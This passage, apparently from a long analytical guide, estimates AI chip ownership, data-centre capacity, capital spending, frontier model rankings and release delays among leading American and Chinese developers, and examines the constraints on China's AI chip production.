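| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | About 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | About 4 million | About 20% |

The five largest American owners increased their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while China's share fell. These data do not list the US military or Israel's defence establishment separately. Any chips they own are included in the last row, with those of smaller cloud companies and unidentified buyers.

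The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, though Epoch AI doubts that smugglers could move the millions needed to close the gap. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, because those are counted under the foreign owner. China's share of ownership may therefore understate what its developers can use.

These estimates start with the sellers' accounts. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter and says roughly how much comes from its largest customers, but not what each one bought. Epoch AI divides the revenue using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the customers' own accounts. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which seemed implausible because AI was driving the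 growth in that spending. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13%.

Company accounts are easy to misread. Epoch AI reads Nvidia's "large cloud service providers" as excluding Meta and its "hyperscalers" as including it, so two statements that such customers brought in about half of Nvidia's revenue may not cover the same companies. Timing causes a larger error. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not start running until months later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two.

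### Owners and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest developers, barely appear in the ownership data because they rent nearly all of their compute. OpenAI gets most of its chips from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. To judge what each developer can train, an assessor needs estimates of how much compute it uses, which Epoch AI published in September 2026.

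| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could rank in either order. Google owned three times as many chips as its AI laboratory used. It says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and it needs more for products such as search. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

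Adding the two tables would count many chips twice. Google and Amazon together owned about 7.5 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic used about 1.2 million, most of which were already included in that 7.5 million. Listing all three as rivals and adding their chips to get 8.7 million would therefore overstate the total.

Leases can also change faster than the tables are updated. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor. SpaceX still owns the chips, but a comparison of developers should now credit them to Anthropic. Epoch AI's database is careful, but its list of record-breaking sites misleadingly shows Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 from September 2024, long before the lease, when xAI was using the site itself.

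Counts also overlap when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Including those chips would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats their inclusion as debatable because OpenAI used to receive a share of the revenue, though it has received none since April 2026. It makes sense to leave them out when judging who will train the best model, because OpenAI cannot decide to use them for training.

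Even a developer's own chips are not all available for training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers and the other half, about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, for research and development. If OpenAI had used all 870,000 for one 90-day training run, the formula would give 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the size of the example above. That is a ceiling, and the actual runs were probably much smaller, because in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

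Estimates for the other companies rest on weaker evidence. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply towards the end of the year, which would explain the gap. The memo comes from a rival and may be biased, but Anthropic was also using about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a single Amazon campus in Indiana, so a total of around a million H100-equivalents is credible.

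### Reading a data centre from outside

Buildings provide a check that does not depend on anybody's accounts. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier research, then studies satellite images and building permits. Permits can reveal the planned equipment, and a series of images shows when each building went up. If the type and number of chips are known, Epoch AI multiplies the number by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise it estimates the power, less reliably, from the cooling equipment visible from above, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat.

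Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. These figures for data centers are for *IT power*, the power the computing hardware needs. Cooling and other losses add 20% to 40%, so an assessor should check whether the figure in a company statement or permit includes them.

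Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that range is about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, so its rank behind New Carlisle in power is uncertain. Colossus 2 ranks first in computing capacity because its chips do more computation per watt.

Comparisons with China need the same care. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, only 7% of its compute. Comparing the two sites by electricity use would therefore make Huawei's look more than twice as strong as it is. Horinger may not be the largest site in China, because Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, most of them in the United States.

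The gap in site size will probably remain for some time. Horinger should reach 351 megawatts in early 2028, while Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts by the middle of that year. Large sites help because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data, which is easier when they are close together. But a site's size is only an upper limit on the training run it can host, since most large sites handle many jobs at once.

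### How fast capacity is growing

Any count of chips is soon too low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. These rates are for new sales. The total stock can grow at a different pace, and it roughly tripled in 2025.

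Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equals that of 2 million H100s, about twice what all Chinese companies together owned nine months earlier.

Capacity at the leading developers is growing faster than in the industry as a whole. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI takes to mean another roughly fourfold increase in computing power. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents, more than the five leading developers combined had a year earlier. Anthropic's spending suggests it is catching up. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's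 has been tripling.

### Comparing the money

Money is a less direct measure than chips, but companies report it sooner and commit it in advance. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the companies' plans for *capital spending*, which is spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets. For 2026, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These add up to as much as $740 billion, and SpaceX planned up to $88 billion more. The combined sum approaches the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence in a year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a total of more than $720 billion for the first four companies, nearly three times their total two years earlier.

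Not all of this capital spending goes on AI chips. A large minority of Amazon's goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure, and none of the companies discloses exactly how much it spends on AI. The totals are therefore better for tracking each company's spending from year to year than for ranking Amazon against Meta.

A comparable total for China is harder to assemble, partly because ByteDance and Huawei are unlisted and do not face the same reporting rules, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of chips. Hardware for Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, while the whole Horinger site cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At those prices, the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 would have cost $35 billion to $80 billion, spread over several years. The higher figure is about a ninth of what the four American companies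 planned to spend in 2026 alone.

Newspapers more often compare *private investment*, the money that venture capital and private equity funds put into AI companies. Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, $12.4 billion in China and $3.6 billion in Israel. The American figure is 23 times the Chinese one, but this ratio exaggerates the difference. The figures leave out what established companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own profits, as well as China's government guidance funds, which are state-run and put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

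The $3.6 billion of private investment in Israel would just about pay for the hardware in the 100,000-chip example at the price of Colossus. But investors spread it over many companies, including 64 that were newly funded that year, and most of it would have gone on salaries and products, so it is not paying for a frontier training run. Only a deliberate national effort or a foreign company could put that much into one cluster.

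Double counting is a bigger risk with money than with chips. The $40 billion OpenAI raised in 2025 counted as private investment. When OpenAI spends that money on renting chips, it appears again in the company's compute bill, which OpenAI's president expected to reach $50 billion in 2026. The cloud company may use the rent to build another data centre, which counts as capital spending, and to buy chips from Nvidia, which counts as Nvidia's revenue. Adding up those four figures would count much of the same money four times. An assessor should compare every actor at the same point in the chain.

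It is uncertain whether the spending can continue. Of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez covers, only Microsoft brought in more cash from its business in the third quarter of 2026 than it spent on capital projects. The others have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. But an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

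### How much a compute lead is worth

Among the top companies, compute is a poor guide to who has the best model. Anthropic ranked third in compute in December 2025, well behind OpenAI, yet a year later its Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index. Meta had almost as much compute as Anthropic but no model in the top ten. Once several developers can carry out a frontier training run, research skill and the choice of what to train seem to matter more than having the most chips.

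China's position also looks better in models than in chips. If the best-supplied Chinese developer had a fifth of the country's million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would have had 200,000. OpenAI reached that number in about the middle of 2024, which would put the Chinese developer about eighteen months behind in compute. Chinese models were only five to nine months behind in the second half of 2026. The Next Web (2026) asks whether China has found a way to compete without spending as much as America.

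It is risky to predict a follower's position from its chips, partly because some developers use theirs more efficiently. If a developer finds a training method that needs half as much arithmetic for the same result, its 100,000 chips can do the work of 200,000. Distillation saves even more arithmetic, and chips rented abroad would make the true difference in compute smaller than it looks. Efficiency is less useful for overtaking a leader, because the leader can adopt an efficient method as soon as it becomes known and apply it to many more chips.

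Raw counts may also understate the advantage of having the newest hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times. Post-training a model on agent tasks requires running it many times, so a developer with the latest chips can do more of this training than its H100-equivalents suggest.

How many years a compute lead represents depends on how fast everyone's compute is growing. When the leading companies' capacity quadruples each year, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips is one year behind. That pace cannot last indefinitely, because OpenAI and Anthropic already used about 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, and within five years they use about 80%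 of it. Their growth would then have to slow to the pace of chip production. If capacity only doubled each year, the same follower would be two years behind.

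## How to compare the leading companies, including models they have not released

At the end of 2025, five American companies had enough chips to train a frontier model. A year later, only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had models close to the most capable.

### The ranking in December 2026

The table gives each company's highest recent score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Company | Model | Public release | ECI |
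|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | About level with Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 166 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155 |

The score for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that those two models top the index. Google's 166 may be too low, because the company has since released two more versions of Gemini 4, called Carbon and Neon.

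The xAI and Meta scores come from Epoch AI's September data and are not quite comparable with the others. The score for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous model, rose from 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 by October. Adding three points to the xAI and Meta scores would still leave them far behind the three leaders. In the September data, both companies' models were six to eight months behind the American frontier at release, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than either. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but on released models xAI and Meta belong with the best Chinese developers rather than the three leaders.

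Other rankings agree on the top two companies but not on their order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra five points more than its predecessor, for a score of 62, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2 and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx, a set of 206 very hard tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

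The two companies also have different strengths. In September, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. An assessor's choice of leader could reasonably depend on which field they care about more.

Outdated indexes cause avoidable mistakes. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that published comparisons put Anthropic ahead, 66 to 61, on a well-known independent index. Those scores came from an old version of the index, and both models scored 53 on the current one.

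### How long first place lasts

Epoch AI's data show which model had the highest score at each release. The table extends that list to December 2026 and shows how long each company held the highest score.

| Took first place | Company | Model | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
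| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 86 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 67 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Level with OpenAI since 17 November |

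First place changed hands eleven times in under four years, and the median time a company held it before losing it was 84 days. OpenAI led for 81% of the time up to 9 November 2026, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%.

These dates can be used to test the common assumption that whoever leads now will lead later. On a random day since March 2023, a prediction that the current leader would also lead six months later would have been right 65% of the time. Predicting OpenAI every time would have been right 77% of the time. Anthropic or Google led on 163 of the days tested, and the same company led six months later in only 14 of those cases.

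Eleven changes in first place are too few to establish a general rule, and some of them may not be real. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point when it took first place in June 2026. Only o1-mini and Fable 5.2 took first place by five points or more.

Even a large lead can disappear quickly. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by five points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. The lead equalled about four months of progress at the usual rate, but OpenAI closed it in eight days because its next model was nearly ready.

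Google recovered just as abruptly. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 at the end of the month. The frontier as a whole takes nearly eight months to gain those nine points. Kan and colleagues predicted Gemini's demise earlier in the year and now admit they were wrong, though they still place Google clearly behind the other two.

The companies in the leading group have changed much less than their ranking. No company other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held first place since GPT-4 came out. It is safer to say that one of these three will have the best model in a year than to name a frontrunner among them.

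### Finding the models that nobody can buy

A company's own documents, its research announcements and the way it releases its models all give clues to what it is holding back.

A *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, sometimes includes the date when employees began using the model. Anthropic's employees had begun using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, distribution stayed strictly limited until Anthropic launched two updated models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for general use, came out on 9 June, 105 days after 24 February.

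Companies also announce results from models they have not named or released. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, Linford (2026) describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two days later, so the unnamed model may have been that one.

A later case more strongly suggests that Anthropic has a newer model than the one it sells. On 1 December, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind *post-quantum encryption*, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Cryptographers worked out that the attack would take a quantum computer many times the age of the universe, so it is not a practical threat.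 OpenAI likewise previewed GPT-6 Astra's mathematics results for weeks before releasing the model, according to *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*.

Such announcements are good evidence that a model exists, but poor evidence of its capability. Companies publicise successes, and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed or how much compute each attempt took. A single proof also cannot be turned into an ECI score, because Epoch AI wants at least four benchmark results before it scores a model.

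With *staged access*, different customers get a model at different times or with different restrictions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Google was therefore four weeks behind if measured by the partner release and six weeks behind if measured by the public release.

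Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in biology and cyber security, and organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Public tests of Fable therefore measure the model and its safeguards together.

The restrictions probably have little effect on overall scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the system passed about 8% of the tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If the unrestricted model had scored 20 percentage points higher on those tasks, the average would have risen by only 1.6 points. The distortion is larger in the restricted fields, so Kan and colleagues published a second ranking that leaves out cyber security, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI behave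 as intended). OpenAI came first in both rankings.

Training schedules limit what a company could be hiding. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, so no model from that run can exist yet. Anthropic could still have an unreleased model that it pre-trained earlier in 2026, or a better post-trained version of a current one.

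### A worked estimate of the delay

The gap between what two companies have in-house depends on how long each of them holds its models back:

true lead = measured lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

The delay for Mythos Preview was 42 days, or 1.4 months, in which the frontier gains about 1.6 ECI points at a rate of 14 points a year. If the delay is counted until the release of Fable 5, it was 3.5 months, or about four points. The shorter delay is the better guide to late 2026, because Anthropic offered Fable 5.2 to all users on the day it announced the model.

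Chinese models were an estimated six to nine months behind the leading American models in early December. If the American leader waits 1.4 months before releasing a model and a Chinese developer waits one week, the true lead is about 1.2 months longer, or roughly seven to ten months. People often add the leader's delay but forget to subtract the follower's. If the Chinese developer also waited six weeks, the measured gap would need no correction.

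The measured lead between Anthropic and OpenAI is close to zero, so which company is ahead depends on how long each waits before releasing a model. If Anthropic waits six weeks and OpenAI four, Anthropic is two weeks ahead, or about half a point. If OpenAI instead waits three months, it is ahead by more than a month and a half, or almost two points. Outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth, so they can't say which company has the better model in-house.

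The estimate rests on one unusual model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking, so the company may release other models faster. On the other hand, staff were already using the model on 24 February, and earlier versions must have existed during training.

### How a lead could compound

A short lead would matter much more if AI did the research that produces the next AI. The company with the best model would improve its models faster than its rivals, and its next model would speed up its research again, so a lead of a few weeks could grow until nobody could catch up.

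How fast this happens depends on how much a better model speeds up research. Suppose company A is five points ahead of company B, and each would gain 14 points a year without help from AI. If a model ten points better makes research 10% faster, A works 5% faster than B and gains 14.7 points while B gains 14. A's lead grows from 5 points to 5.7 in a year, which is too little to notice. But if a model ten points better doubles the speed of research, A works 41% faster than B and gains almost 20 points. Its lead more than doubles, to nearly 11 points, even without counting the extra speed from improvements made during the year.

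The calculation assumes that each company uses only its own models. If A sells its best model and B's researchers are allowed to use it, A's only advantage comes from the models it has not yet released. With a six-week delay before release, that advantage is about 1.6 points, and even under the stronger assumption A would work only 12% faster. Compounding is therefore much more dangerous to rivals if the leader stops selling its best models or sells only weakened versions.

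### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Anthropic has published the most about how much of its development work its own AI does. The company said in a securities filing, reported by Infobae in October 2026, that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

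The 90% is a share of code, which a company can count fairly directly, and securities law gives it a reason to count honestly. The 26% comes from Anthropic's own models rating how far Claude had led each piece of work, with humans supervising. Those models could be systematically biased towards crediting Claude, and other people might define leading and assisting differently. The rise in this figure since February is more convincing than its level, if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

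Neither number measures research speed. If programming used to take a third of a researcher's time and now goes 45 times faster, the whole job goes only about one and a half times faster, because the other two-thirds takes as long as before. More code may also mean longer code, or code for experiments that nobody would previously have thought worth running. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% went no faster, research as a whole would speed up by 35% at most.

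The remaining work seems to be what AI does worst. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The models did best at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. When Hong repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

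But AI is improving quickly at whole projects. Import AI (2026) reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete paid freelance jobs from start to finish. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. In the July results, Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8, a model less than two weeks older.

### Is a lead compounding already?

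Released models give only a hint that AI is speeding up AI development. From September 2024 to June 2026, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose in a nearly straight line, although AI was writing a growing share of the code. Fable 5.2 then scored 174, when the trend predicted about 168 for that week. That is near the top of the range Epoch AI would have expected, and part of the excess comes from the upward drift in scores since September. Bogaart and colleagues call the result "just one data point". Linford reported on 7 November that evaluators had also said Anthropic's pace doubled, but the company's compute was growing several-fold a year, which could explain a faster pace without any help from Claude.

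The best argument for compounding is that the leading companies behave as if they expect it. Anthropic has asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models. If the wait began when staff first got the model, it would last longer than the six weeks when only staff had Mythos Preview.

Limited compute makes it harder for a company to turn a better model into a growing lead. If an AI proposes ten times as many experiments, the company still needs the chips to run them, and leading developers already use a large part of their compute for research. At a company with a slightly better model but fewer chips, researchers, whether human or AI, could spend their time waiting for results.

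Ideas also spread between companies. OpenAI's first reasoning models scored 6.6 points above the previous best, the largest jump in the record. DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini's score about four months later, and Google took first place after 200 days, ending the lead OpenAI had gained from its advance in method.

Staff who change companies take what they know with them. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, Meta set up a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited researchers from its rivals. Llama 4 Maverick had been almost 12 ECI points below the best model at the time. Hiring helped Meta halve that gap, but a year later its Muse Spark model was still six points below the best.

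On this evidence, AI is probably speeding up research at the leading companies modestly, but not yet enough to make a lead permanent. OpenAI's longest period in first place since 2024 was 216 days. If one company stayed first for longer than that and its margin grew, while its rivals had similar compute, there would be a much stronger case that having the best AI helps a company extend its lead.

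### What could stop a leading company

Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside money far more than Google does. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's November 2026 article on its accounts. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from a non-cash accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

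A more serious weakness is that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing fast to pay for it. Its stock market debut in November raised $81 billion (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*), about 9% of the amount it has committed to spend.

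Investors could become less willing to fund AI. Early in November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost about $1.8 trillion after votes on data centres. Most of the large cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic and OpenAI are also spending more cash than their businesses bring in, so a fall in lending would hurt them as well as the two AI companies. Google can pay for research from its search and advertising business if investors lose interest in AI, so a financial shock might move it from third place to first even if its models did not improve.

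A company can also slow itself down. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

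The progress lost in six weeks is smaller than the uncertainty in most ECI scores. But six weeks is half the median time in first place, so the delay could decide who leads on a particular date in 2027. Pre-training would start six weeks late, but the release may be delayed by less than that, because Anthropic can use the freed chips for experiments or for post-training current models.

Regulation would change the ranking mainly if it treated companies differently. A waiting period that applied to every American developer would barely change their order, but it would help foreign developers catch up. A voluntary pause slows only the company that adopts it. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement by setting its own limits, but Linford notes that those limits gave the government no role.

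The harm from losing researchers is harder to measure from outside than the harm from losing money. An assessor can count senior departures, but one departure may do more harm than ten others if that person was the only one who understood how to keep a large training run stable. Anthropic can at least reverse its transfer of 100 people, since they still work there. If they had left for OpenAI, Anthropic would have lost their work and its closest rival would have gained it.

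## How to assess China's chances

China could build the most capable model through its commercial developers, a state-run national project, or its army. The evidence for these three routes is very uneven, so an assessor should estimate each one separately before giving an overall figure for China.

### Companies, state and army

Only the companies are publicly known to have trained models near the frontier. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance each develop their own, and the best Chinese model was about six to nine months behind the frontier in early December. New competitors can appear quickly. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025. According to Gul, within 12 months they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

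Beijing has shown no public sign of starting a national project to train a single frontier model, but it has built infrastructure that such a project could use. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a state programme to expand the country's computing capacity. In 2023, a year into the programme, China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres. A project to build one model would also need an organisation with authority over the chips, and researchers from companies that now compete with one another. Setting up such an organisation or bringing those researchers together would be a stronger warning sign than building another data centre.

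The People's Liberation Army (PLA) appears to be a customer of these companies. Anthropic says that DeepSeek models help the PLA coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and carry out cyber attacks. Anthropic has an interest in drawing attention to this, but the claim is plausible because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so any army can download them. If so, the PLA is using a near-frontier model that it did not build.

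Procurement notices, in which army units invite bids or name the winners, can help show whether China's army is a builder of AI or only a user or holder. A notice for a software licence, or for adapting an existing model to a military task, points to a user or holder, while one for tens of thousands of AI chips would point to a builder. Secret contracts do not appear in public notices, so the notices can show that the army buys models but cannot prove that it trains none.

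### Why China makes so few AI chips

All three candidates depend on the same supply of chips. The United States limits which chips China can buy and restricts the machines and parts it needs to make its own.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* traces US limits on selling finished chips to China. In October 2022 the US government banned sales of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections but roughly the same arithmetic speed. The government banned those a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200. The H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which makes it good at running models, but it is much less useful for training them. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in China before the government restricted them in April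 2025.

Chinese developers therefore rely increasingly on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI finds that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

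Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's links 72 in a rack. But distant chips in Huawei's system have to share connections, which can become congested. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

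Manufacturing is the next obstacle. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese process used to make Nvidia's newest chips.

SMIC also has to throw away many of the processors it makes. If defects are spread evenly over the silicon, the share of working pieces, called the *yield*, falls steeply as each piece gets larger:

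yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² AI processor would have a yield of 12%. This probably explains why Huawei reduced each of the two pieces of silicon in its chips from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm². On the same assumptions, that would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, but each chip would have less computing power. *China AI Chips*, a page by the consultancy ChoZan, reports that SMIC's yield is 20% to 40%, while competitive production usually needs more than 80%.

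Huawei's AI chips are also slow to produce. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank silicon to finished chip. Similar chips take about three months in Taiwan.

SMIC can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC's advanced factories could produce tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. The scarcest part is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before an American ban took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

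Chinese memory makers are not ready to replace those imports. CXMT, the largest, is preparing to make an advanced type of HBM, but only a little over 20% of its chips are usable, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). The shortage has driven up prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory. That was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000, so an Ascend buyer gets about a sixth as much arithmetic per dollar.

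The table gives Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 by type of memory.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
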